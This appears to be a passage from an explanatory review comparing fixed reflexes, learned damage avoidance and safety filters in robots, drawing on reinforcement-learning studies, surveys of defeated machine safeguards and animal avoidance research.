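Robots also have to cope with worse sensor readings than they had in training. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, tested how well a damage budget survives this. They trained simulated cars with two standard methods, PPO and TRPO, and with versions of both that adjust λ to stay within such a budget. Then they froze the policies and added random noise to the readings, scaled to each reading's range. This is how often a car exceeded the safety limit for a run:

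| Training method | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 19.5% | 14.6% | 13.8% |
| PPO with a budget | 3.7% | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| TRPO | 19.7% | 20.5% | 22.0% |

The budget made PPO about five times safer when readings were accurate, but less safe than plain PPO when they had 5% noise, even though the test limit was four times the training budget. Noise in the car's own actions raised the budgeted policy's failures only from 3.7% to 4.2%, so the problem seems to have been inaccurate readings rather than imprecise movement.

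GS and colleagues ran 10,000 tests for each setting, but they trained only one policy with each method, so the methods might have ranked differently if trained again. The noise also made the cars drive badly. At 5% noise, the budgeted PPO car failed its task in 83% of runs.

A fixed reflex on the same noisy sensor would also trip by mistake. Suppose the lifting arm's motor is at 70 °C, the cutoff is at 80 °C, and the sensor's random error has a standard deviation of 5 °C. If the cutoff checks the temperature once a second, it will trip by mistake about every 44 seconds. Requiring three high readings in a row reduces this to about once a day, provided the errors are independent. The advantage of the fixed reflex is that an engineer can calculate how often it will trip by mistake and correct the problem without training anything.

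Evidence from other systems supports the same conclusion. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested robot policies that handle objects and found that changes in the scene or the instructions sharply reduced how often they finished a task safely. Rewording the instruction almost eliminated one policy's safe successes. These policies were fine-tuned rather than trained with damage penalties, so the result is only indirect evidence about learned avoidance. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of diabetes control, calls the question of whether safety constraints hold when conditions change "largely unexplored". It proposes a safety filter that works without retraining the policy.

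Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, also conclude that safety training alone is not enough. Their filter adapts to changes in properties such as friction or mass. It uses recent movements to estimate how the robot now behaves, predicts the result of each proposed action, and allows the action only if the predicted clearance from a hazard exceeds a margin.

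The margin comes from the filter's own recent errors. In the basic version of the method, the program sorts the last t errors by size and takes the one in position

q = (t + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

where δ is the share of errors that may exceed the margin. With 19 past errors and δ at 10%, q is 18, so the margin equals the second-largest error. If the robot picks up an unexpectedly heavy load, its predictions get worse and the margin widens. The first few movements after the change still rely on the old margin, however. In simulation, the method reduced violations compared with earlier ones, including in conditions outside its training.

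### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies compares a penalty-trained policy with a fixed reflex on the same robot after changing the hazards, the loads and the body. Meng and colleagues came closest by comparing SafeFall with damping under an unfamiliar walking controller, but they retrained the trigger first and varied no other condition.

A four-legged robot would suit such an experiment, because it can overheat and fall but is less fragile than a humanoid. One version would have only fixed reflexes, another only learned avoidance, and a third both. A fourth version with neither, tested at least in simulation, would show how dangerous each test was. All of them should have the same sensors, since a reflex without a temperature reading would perform worse than a learned policy with one for reasons unrelated to learning.

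The team could train the policy with loads up to 5 kg and air temperatures up to 35 °C, then test it at 8 kg and 45 °C. To test a changed body, they could use a second robot with one stiff joint. To test a new hazard, they could block an air vent or let a foot jam in a grating. The people who set the reflex thresholds should not know about these tests in advance, because they could then choose thresholds to suit conditions that the policy's designers didn't know about.

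The team would then fix every threshold, freeze every policy, and count damage, completed tasks and false stops separately. Showing with 95% confidence that a protection fails less than 1% of the time requires about 300 trials without a failure, so most of the testing would have to be in simulation, with fewer trials on real robots.

The case for fixed protection would be much stronger if damage rises steadily with learned avoidance as the load increases beyond 5 kg, but stays level with reflexes. Learned avoidance would gain support if a policy frees a robot's jammed foot before anything breaks, when none of the robot's reflexes has a threshold for that hazard.

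## Which protection can be overridden, and by whom

A protection that suits the situation can still fail if something keeps it from taking effect. The lifting arm's policy can't override the temperature cutoff, because the cutoff removes power from the motor, but a technician with access to the firmware can raise the threshold. Nobody on the warehouse floor can switch off avoidance learned from a heat penalty, but a larger reward for deliveries or another round of training can weaken it unintentionally.

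### A reflex that the policy cancels

The standard argument that a policy can't override a protection comes from work on filters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places a filter, called a shield, after the policy. The shield corrects an action if and only if it is unsafe, so its guarantee does not depend on how well the policy has learned. However, the shield needs a rough but cautious model of the surroundings. For instance, a shield that keeps a car from driving off a cliff has to brake early enough for the car to stop before the edge.

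This works because the shield has final control over the motors. The reaction that makes an arm go limp also has final control, and it suspends the arm's policy. A humanoid can't suspend its policy because it needs the policy to stay upright while it withdraws, so the reflex and the policy command the same joints at the same time.

Wang and colleagues studied this conflict on a Unitree G1 with touch-sensitive patches on its wrists, elbows, knees, chest, back and feet. Each patch has 128 pressure sensors, each with its own threshold based on its readings during ordinary movement. When a connected group of sensors crosses its thresholds, the program locates the contact within 5 milliseconds, then calculates a whole-body withdrawal in less than 4 milliseconds. The calculation keeps the supporting feet in place and limits how far the centre of mass moves sideways, because the robot can't correct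 its balance until the policy's next update.

To test whether the reflex's speed matters, the team had the robot swing its arm down onto a box and, in some trials, delayed the reflex by an extra 20 milliseconds, about one cycle of the policy. The delay raised the first force peak from 14.25 to 21.64 newtons and the impulse from 0.1225 to 0.2632 newton-seconds. Reflexes on rigid arms do little about the initial impact, but a soft layer can delay the force peak by a few tens of milliseconds, long enough for a 10-millisecond reflex to help. The test covered only one fairly light blow.

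Even a reflex this fast can fail if the policy counteracts it. The G1's policy learned to follow a reference movement and to correct any departure from it, including those caused by random pushes during training. It therefore corrects a withdrawal just as it would correct the effect of a push. Suppose the robot's elbow is at 40 degrees and the reflex bends it to 60. If the reference movement calls for 42 degrees, the policy commands 42, which pushes the arm back towards the obstacle.

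Wang and colleagues' main remedy is to hide the reflex from the policy. If Δq is the change that the reflex makes to the joint angles, the program subtracts it from what the policy receives and adds it to what the policy commands:

angles the policy receives = true angles − Δq

angles sent to the motors = policy's command + Δq

In the example, the policy receives 40 degrees and commands 42, but the motor gets a target of 62. The arm stays withdrawn while the policy continues as if the arm had not moved away.

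This was not quite enough, because a withdrawal also changes how the rest of the body moves, and the policy still learned to compensate indirectly. The team therefore added a penalty to the training reward:

r = −‖command with the reflex hidden − command without any reflex‖²

The second command is what the policy would have produced without the contact. The policy still receives the contact's location and direction through separate inputs, because it needs them to walk away afterwards.

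The team then removed one part of the design at a time. In the table, the compensation score is positive when the policy opposes the reflex and negative when the policy reinforces it. Withdrawal is the distance averaged over the period from 0.2 to 1 second after contact.

| Version | Compensation score | Withdrawal (cm) | Impulse in first 100 ms (N·s) | Survival | Hit the obstacle again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
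| Full design | −9.1% | 11.06 | 3.42 | 99.2% | 59.4% |
| Reflex not hidden | 29.7% | 6.74 | 4.22 | 99.2% | 58.3% |
| No reflexes during training | 25.0% | 5.65 | 4.34 | 82.0% | 90.9% |
| No training in walking away | −8.7% | 7.03 | 3.63 | 77.3% | 88.0% |

When the reflex was not hidden, the robot's withdrawal fell by 39%. But the robot survived just as many trials and hit the obstacle again slightly less often, so measuring only falls and repeated collisions would not have revealed this loss.

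A policy can also weaken a reflex by slowing it down. Wang and colleagues added their withdrawal to the reference movement of a large general-purpose policy that had not been trained with reflexes. The robot still withdrew, but later and more gradually, because the command had to pass through a policy trained to move smoothly. In their own design, contact on a part of the body without a patch triggers no reflex.

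### The price of a risk

A reward penalty has no last word over the motors, and a competing reward can outweigh it. Suppose the lifting arm earns a bonus b for taking a shortcut and loses 10 points if it damages itself on the way. If the chance of damage is p, the shortcut changes the expected reward by

b − 10p

This is positive when p is below b/10. The risk is worth taking when the chance of damage is below 10% for a bonus of 1 point, or below 30% for a bonus of 3 points.

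If damage also costs the arm its bonus, the limits are a little stricter. The risk then pays when

p < b / (b + 10)

which gives about 9% for a bonus of 1 point and 23% for a bonus of 3.

Neither limit covers the arm's whole working life. With a 5% risk of damage and a 1-point bonus, each shortcut gains half a point on average, so the trained arm keeps taking shortcuts. After 14 of them, it is more likely than not to have damaged itself at least once.

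Delay weakens the penalty further. If the damage appears 100 decisions after the shortcut, which is two seconds for a policy like Olaf's, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the 10-point penalty to about 3.7 points. If the 1-point bonus arrives at once, taking the shortcut gives a higher expected return as long as the chance of damage is below about 27%.

Whoever sets the bonus therefore also sets the strength of the protection. A manager who asks for triple points on urgent deliveries may not realise that this also triples the acceptable risk of damage. The change doesn't affect a frozen policy until engineers retrain it, so the connection may be hard to spot. A damage budget is less vulnerable, because training raises λ until the average damage is back within the limit. Changing the bonus has no effect on a temperature cutoff.

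A penalty can also fail without any change to the competing reward. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated running robot to stay below a speed limit, sometimes with a leg missing. Subtracting the penalty from the reward cut the safety cost from 6,423 to 393, although the robot also earned about a fifth less reward. Putting the same penalty in the training algorithm's loss function instead left the safety cost at 6,423.

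Coursey and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too weak in that position. But the reward, forgetting and cost are all identical, to the last reported digit, to the results without a penalty, so the penalty probably had no effect. An engineer who read the code might still have believed the robot was penalized for speeding.

### Taking the filter away

A safety filter can override both the policy and the bonus, but people can remove it. They may do so to save computation, because many filters solve an optimisation problem at every control step and a humanoid has limited computing power on board. The remaining policy may be less safe than its record with the filter suggests.

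In the earlier example with three swing speeds, the arm's policy never learned to stop commanding fast swings. Without the filter, the arm would carry them out and hit the table.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this dependence on a simulated Crazyflie, a small drone with four rotors. The drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds within limits on its position, speed and tilt. A perfect flight scored 250 points. The team trained some policies with a filter and subtracted points whenever the filter had to correct an action:

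r = task reward − α‖proposed action − executed action‖²

If a lifting arm's policy commands a swing at 1 metre per second and the filter reduces it to 0.6, the squared difference is 0.16. The penalty is then 0.016 points when α is 0.1 and 1.6 points when α is 10. Only the larger penalty gives the policy much incentive to command the slower swing itself.

The drone's scores depended strongly on this penalty:

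| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy that scored best with the filter, at α = 1, lost 85% of its score without it. At α = 10, removing the filter didn't change the average score, but the scores varied more than three times as much.

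These scores measure how closely the drone followed its path, which it can do well while breaking its speed limit. In the final tests, no policy broke any limits with the filter on, but all of them did with it off. A larger α reduced the number of violations without the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing the filter even after training with a correction penalty.

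In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tried to make the filter unnecessary. They corrected unsafe actions during training and added a safety reward that trained the policy to avoid actions that needed correcting. They then ran a Unitree G1 without a filter, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that would have made an ordinary policy fail.

This result shows that a policy can avoid becoming dependent on its filter, but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) explains that a filter's guarantee covers the corrected action, not the policy itself. The theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* likewise covers only a robot that keeps its filter running. Wu and colleagues say that using the same filter in training and in operation is critical to their method.

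A robot can complete its tasks just as well without a filter and still be unsafe. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), robot policies completed about 80% of their tasks with or without a filter. Without it, they were in an unsafe state 56% of the time, and every run included at least one violation. The policies had learned from demonstrations, and the team added the filter only after training, so they were unsafe because they had never learned to be safe, not because they had become dependent on the filter.

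### What further training erodes

Engineers may retrain a working policy when the robot's job or surroundings change. Lipton and colleagues' agents lost their learned avoidance of danger while training on a single task. Retraining for a different task could weaken this avoidance faster, because the new training may contain no examples of the old danger.

In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) tested this in a simulation where an agent had to cross a frozen lake, a four-by-four grid, without falling into a hole. After the agent had learned a safe route, they moved the holes, retrained it on the new map and tested it again on the old one. The agent's input included which map it was on, so it could in principle have kept a separate route for each.

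| Retraining method | Safe choices in dangerous squares, old map | Fully safe crossings, old map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

All three retrained versions crossed the new map every time. Ordinary retraining spoiled only 12% of the choices in dangerous squares (first column), but one bad choice on the agent's route can ruin the whole crossing. In a second game, about collecting apples, the same kind of retraining spoiled 7% of the choices, yet every run stayed safe, presumably because the agent never reached the squares where it would have chosen badly.

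Elastic weight consolidation, a common remedy for forgetting, estimates which of the network's weights mattered most for the old task and penalizes changes to them. Anisimov and colleagues point out that a strong enough reward can override this penalty too.

SafeAdapt sets a hard limit instead. Before retraining, the program calculates a range for every weight w such that the policy provably makes safe choices as long as all its weights stay within their ranges:

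w_old − m ≤ w ≤ w_old + m

If a weight was 0.50, its margin m is 0.03 and an update would raise it to 0.56, the program sets it to 0.53. The method needs a complete list of the situations in which some action is dangerous, which is feasible for a small grid but not for a robot arm, whose joints can take any angle. Performance on the new task also dropped somewhat on an eight-by-eight grid, because the weights have to stay within their old ranges while the policy learns the task.

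Coursey and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to do a series of tasks, such as operating a tap and pressing a button, without tipping over a nearby coffee mug. One method, CPO, limited expected safety costs during training. Violations rose sharply when the task changed from the tap to the button, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same. They rose again when the button task returned.

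Some of the first rise may have come from learning an unfamiliar movement. The second rise is better evidence of forgetting, because the arm had already practised the button task under the same rule. A method that combined a penalty for violations with elastic weight consolidation avoided these rises, but its average success rate was 14%, compared with 85% for CPO. An arm that seldom completes its task may have fewer chances to knock over a mug.

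*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes experiments on a real robot in which a method called Safe Continual Domain Adaptation reduced forgetting during retraining and kept average safety costs under control in the tested conditions. It also warns that a robot can lose its safety while keeping its task performance. An engineer who checks only that the lifting arm still delivers crates after an update could easily miss this loss.

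Retraining the policy doesn't change an 80 °C cutoff, which is a clear advantage of fixed reflexes. A separate filter can also keep working after an update, but Anisimov and colleagues warn that it may hide that the policy no longer behaves safely on its own. Engineers could check for this by comparing the number of corrections the filter makes before and after each update. If the arm completes as many deliveries as before but needs three times as many corrections, its learned avoidance has probably weakened.

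### Why people defeat protective devices

Fixed protections are more vulnerable to people. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024 by Germany's statutory accident insurance, DGUV, gives the best available figures, which cover factory machines in general. DGUV's research institute surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them workplace safety professionals. On average, they estimated that people had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of the machines in the companies they knew, 17.2% temporarily for a particular task and 10% permanently.

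Respondents from wood and metal companies put the total at 39.6%, compared with 22.4% in the chemical industry. About 45% of respondents said people often or permanently defeated movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when they open, but only 15% said this of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

Respondents most often linked the practice to tasks that require a close view of the moving machine:

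- finding and clearing faults (63.3%)
- setting up and adjusting the machine (52.1%)
- repairs (51.1%)

KANBrief (2012) explains that many machines have no safe mode for such work, so people can't do it without defeating a safeguard. Even where a safe mode exists, people can be tempted to defeat the safeguard because visibility is poor or the pace is slow. *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* describes interviews at a few small and medium-sized firms with computer-controlled machine tools, where operators, supervisors and managers generally regarded defeating safeguards as normal. The researchers caution against extrapolating from so small a sample.

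Half of the respondents to the survey in DGUV's report said that a superior had known of a defeated safeguard. In companies where managers tolerated the practice, respondents put the share of affected machines at 33%, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. About a quarter of all respondents knew of an accident that had resulted. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a report on the same survey, attributes roughly 10,000 occupational injuries a year to defeated safeguards.

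These are estimates from people who chose to answer, not counts of machines, and they show no clear trend. DGUV reports that about 1,000 experts consulted for a 2006 study put the share of affected machines at 37% or more. Most respondents to the later survey believed the problem had declined, but their estimate for wood and metal companies is no lower than the 2006 figure.

The rates in these surveys may not apply to a temperature cutoff, which mainly protects the robot, because the safeguards surveyed protect people. But the motive probably does apply. If the lifting arm's cutoff interrupts several lifts a day, someone under pressure to finish a shift has a reason to want a higher threshold. This makes false stops a safety problem as well as a nuisance. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) recommends protective devices that don't obstruct the work. A policy that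 keeps the motor cool would also help, because people have little reason to tamper with a cutoff that seldom trips.

Learned avoidance has no separate part that a worker on the warehouse floor could disable. Fewer people can override it, and each has more power, because an engineer who can retrain the policy may change every robot in a fleet with one update.

### Overrides that designers want

Some overrides are desirable. A robot should accept damage to itself if that spares a person from injury, and a protection that nothing can override might stop it from doing so.

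Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, demonstrate such a case on a Unitree G1. After a light push, the robot steadies itself and keeps clear of a person, whom the team represents with boxes. If the push is strong, it stops trying to balance, falls away from the person and protects its head and hands.

A learned filter produces this behaviour. For each possible action a, a neural network estimates Q(a), the worst harm that would follow, where a value above zero means that the robot enters the protected area. Training teaches the filter to keep this total low:

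‖a − a_proposed‖² + λ max(0, Q(a) + δ)

The first term penalizes changes to the policy's action, and the second penalizes harm, with δ as a safety margin. Suppose δ is zero and the policy proposes a step towards the person to regain its balance, which has a Q of 0.3. Falling away has a Q of −0.1, but its squared distance from the proposed action is 4. If λ is 10, the step scores 3 and the fall scores 4, so the robot steps towards the person. If λ is 100, the step scores 30 and the fall still scores 4, so the robot falls away. The team raises λ during training so that safety comes to outweigh keeping the policy's action.

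The formula also works when no action is safe. An ideal version of the filter then picks an action whose predicted harm exceeds the minimum by at most

D² / λ

where D is the greatest distance between any two actions. If D² is 20 and λ is 1,000, the difference is at most 0.02. The real filter is less exact, because both the filter and the harm estimate are learned approximations.

In a simulated task where the humanoid walked while avoiding a protected area, FAITH had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward the robot earned without a filter. In the task with pushes, it had the highest safety rate of the methods tested. The robot received no reward for falling away from the protected area, but the designers decided what counted as harm and ranked the person's space above the robot's balance.

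Reward penalties can also let a robot override its self-protection when that is desirable. If injuring a person carries a penalty of 1,000 points and damaging the robot carries a penalty of 10, the robot should accept certain damage whenever this lowers the chance of an injury by more than one percentage point. But under the same penalties, a delivery bonus of 20 points would make a 1% risk of injury worthwhile. Ranking people first, the robot second and the task third avoids this, because no bonus can then outweigh a person's safety.

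A fixed reflex permits an exception only if its designers planned one. They could, for example, let the arm exceed its 80 °C limit while it holds a load off a trapped person, with a second cutoff at 95 °C that allows no exceptions. With the motor from the earlier heat calculation at 10 amperes, the extra time would be

120 × ln((125 − 80) / (125 − 95)) ≈ 49 seconds

That might be long enough to free someone. What can trigger the exception matters a great deal, because a policy that could request it might learn to do so for every heavy crate. Using a separate sensor that detects people, or a button that only a supervisor can use, would prevent the delivery reward from influencing when the exception is triggered.

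People who maintain robots also need planned exceptions. About 12% of respondents in DGUV's survey considered defeating a safeguard tolerable in exceptional circumstances, and some added that other protective measures should then replace it. On the lifting arm, a maintenance mode could greatly slow the joints so that a technician can work close to them while they move, with the temperature cutoff still active.

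## Whether learned avoidance outlasts the danger

Learned avoidance may keep steering a robot away from a place after the danger there has gone. Suppose the lifting arm rides on a wheeled base and once damaged itself on a loose floor plate along the short route to the shelf, so it learned to take a detour. A technician fixes the plate, but the robot may go on taking the detour for years. Psychologists found similar behaviour in animals in the mid-twentieth century, and their explanations help predict when a robot would behave this way.

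### Fear as an acquired drive

Neal Miller, an American psychologist, argued that learned fear can drive behaviour, just as hunger does without any training. *Fear conditioning and extinction as a function of escape* summarises his 1948 experiment, which used a box with a white compartment and a black one. Miller gave rats electric shocks in the white compartment and let them escape to the black one. When he stopped the shocks, the rats kept running to the black compartment. He then changed the door so that a rat in the white compartment could open it by turning a wheel, and the rats learned to do this without any further shocks. Miller concluded that fear of the white compartment had become an acquired drive, a motive that comes from experience and can lead an animal to learn new behaviour.

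Miller's choice of colours weakens the result a little, because rats prefer the dark. The same paper compared rats that escaped from white to black with rats that escaped from black to white. After the shocks stopped, the white-to-black rats ran faster and kept escaping for nearly twice as many trials. Some of the fear in Miller's box may have been inborn.

Avoidance was also hard to explain. A rat that runs in time receives no shock, but shocks are absent nearly all the time, so *Safety out of control* asks how the absence of one can reinforce running. Orval Mowrer's answer was the two-factor theory, which *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) reviews along with its rivals. According to Mowrer, the animal first learns to fear a signal, such as a tone, that comes before the shock. It then learns to run because running gets it away from the tone and relieves the fear,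 and it avoids the shock only as a by-product.

Some learning programs work in much the same way. In an actor-critic program, the critic learns how good or bad each situation is, and the actor learns which actions to take. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* points out that such programs embody aspects of two-factor theory. Relief appears in them as a positive prediction error:

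δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the tone has a value of −5 because a shock usually follows, and the safe side of the box has a value of 0. An animal that crosses over receives no reward, but the prediction error δ is 0 + 0 − (−5) = 5. This strengthens the crossing as much as an unexpected reward of 5 points would.

### Why the dogs kept jumping

Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne trained dogs to jump a barrier when a signal warned of a shock. In one experiment, Solomon and his colleagues then sounded the warning buzzer repeatedly without shocks, a procedure called extinction, which normally reduces fear. Krypotos and colleagues report that the dogs kept jumping long after the experimenters had permanently turned off the shock device. According to Mowrer, the dogs should have stopped once their fear had gone.

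Evidence also suggests that fear fades while avoidance continues. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* recounts Solomon's observation that his animals "learn to relax" when they receive the warning. Kamin and colleagues tested this in rats trained to work for food. They gave the rats 1, 3, 9 or 27 trials of avoiding a shock after a warning sound, then played the sound while the rats worked. Frightened rats work less, but the sound reduced their work less after 27 trials.

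The actor-critic example gives a similar result. If the critic's learning rate is 0.1, each safe crossing reduces the tone's negative value by a tenth, so 27 crossings take it from −5 to about −0.3. By then crossing brings hardly any relief, but the actor's preference for it stays strong because crossing has never turned out worse than expected.

Seligman and Johnston explained the dogs' behaviour through expectations. A dog expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it jumps. Because it always jumps, it never finds out that staying has become safe. Krypotos and colleagues say this account also explains why avoidance declines when someone blocks the escape while the signal sounds. But it doesn't explain why fear can return when the escape is blocked. In a later model by Lovibond, the expectation of a shock causes the fear, so fear would return once the animal could no longer jump.

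Two-factor theory has other problems. Rats can learn to avoid shocks that come at regular intervals without a signal. In an experiment by Krypotos and colleagues, people who had received shocks after pictures of one shape were quicker to avoid that shape than to approach it, even after the team had detached the electrodes. Avoiding the picture had never brought them relief. But *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that the theory's basic ideas still guide research.

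Avoidance does not always persist, either. In *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, rats had two days to learn to escape a foot shock by stepping onto a platform. This training did not make it harder for them to unlearn their fear later. Longer training, however, can make avoidance more persistent. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* compared rats trained for 8 days with rats trained for 20. When the researchers retested rats that still avoided after extinction, avoidance fell in the 8-day group but not in the 20-day group. When they removed the platform, the 20-day rats still spent unusually long where it had been.

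### A robot that never tries the repaired route

A robot can avoid a repaired route without anything like fear. Suppose a trip along the short route earns 10 points and the detour earns 6. The robot updates its estimate for a route only after taking it:

Q ← Q + 0.1(reward − Q)

On one trip, the loose plate causes damage worth 150 points, so the robot's total for that trip is −140. The estimate for the short route drops from 10 to

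10 + 0.1(−140 − 10) = −5

After the repair, the short route is worth 10 points again, but its estimate is still −5, while the detour's is 6. A greedy policy, which always takes the route with the highest estimate, therefore takes the detour every time. Because it never tries the short route, the −5 is never corrected. This is a simple form of learned drive, in which avoidance acquired in training continues to influence behaviour after it has stopped serving its purpose.

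The estimate doesn't get worse, though. Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018) make the same point about anxious people in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*. Avoiding a situation slows the correction of a mistaken belief about it but can't strengthen the belief.

Random choices eventually correct the estimate. Suppose the robot picks at random between the two routes on 5% of its trips, so it takes the short one on 2.5%. After n safe visits, the estimate is

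Q = 10 − 15 × 0.9ⁿ

That puts the short route's estimated value at 5.8 after 12 visits and 6.2 after 13, when it first exceeds the detour's. The robot takes the short route on 2.5% of trips, so 13 visits take about 520 trips on average. It takes the detour on about 507 of those trips and loses 4 points each time, for a total of about 2,000 points, compared with only 150 from the original damage.

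With random choices on 1% of trips, the correction would take about 2,600 trips. But designers have good reason to keep random choices rare, because each one risks more damage while the plate is loose. If every trip over the plate caused the same damage, the robot would lose an average of 3.65 points per trip to random visits, more than half of what it earns by taking the detour.

A larger penalty makes the avoidance last longer, but not in proportion. If the penalty had been 450 points, the estimate would have fallen to −35, and the robot would need 23 visits, or about 920 trips. The strength of a punishment also mattered in Miller's experiments. According to the encyclopedia entry *Miller, Neal Elgar*, he gave hungry rats a shock at the end of an alley where they had learned to find food. On later trials the rats stopped partway, and they stopped farther from the food if the shock had been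 stronger.

A policy frozen at deployment cannot unlearn an avoidance. This matters only if the policy avoids something whether or not its sensors still detect danger. Olaf's frozen policy eases the torque when the neck motor is hot and should stop doing so when the motor cools, much as a fixed reflex would. But a frozen policy that has learned to avoid a stretch of floor because of a loose plate, and has no input that shows whether the plate is still loose, will avoid that stretch indefinitely.

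### A fear signal from stored examples

A robot can also avoid something that has never harmed it. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated agent examples of danger in advance. The agent had to reach a goal in a street scene called Sidewalk. Stepping into the street ended the attempt but carried no penalty, so ordinary training gave the agent little information about the danger.

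The researchers first recorded 38 short sequences in which an agent approached the danger within three steps, and 38 in which it moved in other directions. They trained a neural network with a memory to tell the two kinds apart. While the agent learned the task, this network compared its last three views with the stored examples and estimated p, the probability that it was repeating the dangerous behaviour. The fear signal was a penalty:

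penalty = wp if p is above the threshold, otherwise 0

Here w is a fixed weight. A threshold of 0.25 penalizes even a faint resemblance to the dangerous examples, while 0.95 penalizes only a close match.

The team trained each version five times, for 1,000 attempts of up to 150 steps. For comparison, it also tested an older fear signal that used single images instead of sequences:

| Fear signal | Average steps per attempt | Average task reward | Highest task reward |
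|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 0 | None |
| Single images | 61 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

At the lowest threshold, the agent kept away from anything that looked dangerous. In one run it moved to a place where the penalty was zero. Sanchez and colleagues compare this with generalised anxiety disorder. According to a theory they cite, people with the disorder store irrelevant details of a threat and come to feel constantly at risk. At the highest threshold, the agent took more risks and found the goal more often.

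The single-image signal, which was meant to keep the agent alive, had a worse effect. It penalised the agent slightly all the time, so the agent could score higher by dying early. Its attempts were about half as long as those without any fear signal.

The comparison with anxiety is suggestive but weakly supported. The team expected the lowest threshold to produce the longest attempts, but the middle threshold did, and the results for the two overlap. None of the agents learned the task well. Their average reward was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for earlier methods that started from a known good policy.

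Sanchez and colleagues never removed the danger, so they didn't test whether the avoidance would outlast it. The design suggests it would, because the memory network doesn't change while the agent learns the task. If the street became safe, the agent would still receive the penalty each time it approached, no matter how many safe visits it had made. The wheeled robot, by contrast, improves its estimate of −5 whenever it tries the short route.

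Avoidance can spread beyond the original danger in people too. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers learned to sort arbitrary symbols into two groups. The researchers then paired one symbol with a shock and let the volunteers prevent shocks by pressing a button. The volunteers also pressed it more often for other symbols in the same group, although no shock had ever followed those symbols.

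### When a fixed reflex is out of date

A fixed reflex has no memory of past damage. If a blocked air vent keeps making the lifting arm's motor overheat, the cutoff trips each time. Once a technician clears the vent and the motor stays cool, the cutoff stops tripping, without retraining or trial visits.

But a reflex responds to a sensor reading, and the reading can be wrong. Take the motor from the earlier heat calculation, which levels off at 89 °C when it runs at 8 amperes and has a cutoff at 100 °C. If its temperature sensor begins to read 12 degrees too high, the cutoff will trip when the motor is really at 88 °C. Starting from room temperature, the motor gets there in

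120 × ln 64 ≈ 499 seconds

An arm that could once hold a crate all shift now loses power after about eight minutes because its reflex misfires. A limit can also become outdated. If a technician fits a motor that tolerates 120 °C but leaves the old cutoff in place, the arm will keep stopping for a danger that no longer exists. In both cases, the reflex keeps misfiring until someone changes it.

A learned policy has the same problem if it relies on the same faulty sensor. It would probably reduce the torque too early instead of stopping the arm.

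The main difference is that people notice a false stop more easily than an unnecessary detour. A false stop interrupts the work and usually leaves a record, so someone has a reason to investigate, though they may also be tempted to bypass the cutoff. A robot that takes an unnecessary detour still delivers its crates, and slower deliveries may be the only sign of the problem.

### Returning to the avoided route

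The most direct remedy is to make the robot try what it avoids. Therapists do something similar in exposure with response prevention, in which a patient gradually enters a feared situation without the usual protective behaviour. Moutoussis and colleagues describe it as the first-line treatment for adult obsessive-compulsive disorder in England. A supervisor could block the wheeled robot's detour and send the robot down the short route 13 times, which is much faster than waiting for 520 ordinary trips. Its fixed reflexes should stay on during these trips in case the repair has failed.

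However, thirteen safe trips are not strong evidence that a route is safe. If the plate still caused damage once in 20 trips, the robot would have about a 51% chance of completing all 13 without damage. The short route would then be worth only 2.5 points on average, so the robot would have been right to prefer the detour. The technician could learn more by inspecting the plate than from the robot's first few trips.

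A robot that learns faster after a surprise would need fewer trips. Yamamori and Robinson (2023), in *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, describe models of human learning in which the learning rate α changes with the size of recent errors:

α_new = η|error| + (1 − η)α

Suppose η is 0.3, α starts at 0.1, and an error of 15 points counts as 1. The first safe trip then raises α to 0.37, and the robot comes to prefer the short route over the detour after 4 visits instead of 13. With the same 5% of random choices, it would take about 160 trips to make those 4 visits. But the robot could overreact to a single lucky trip along a dangerous route.

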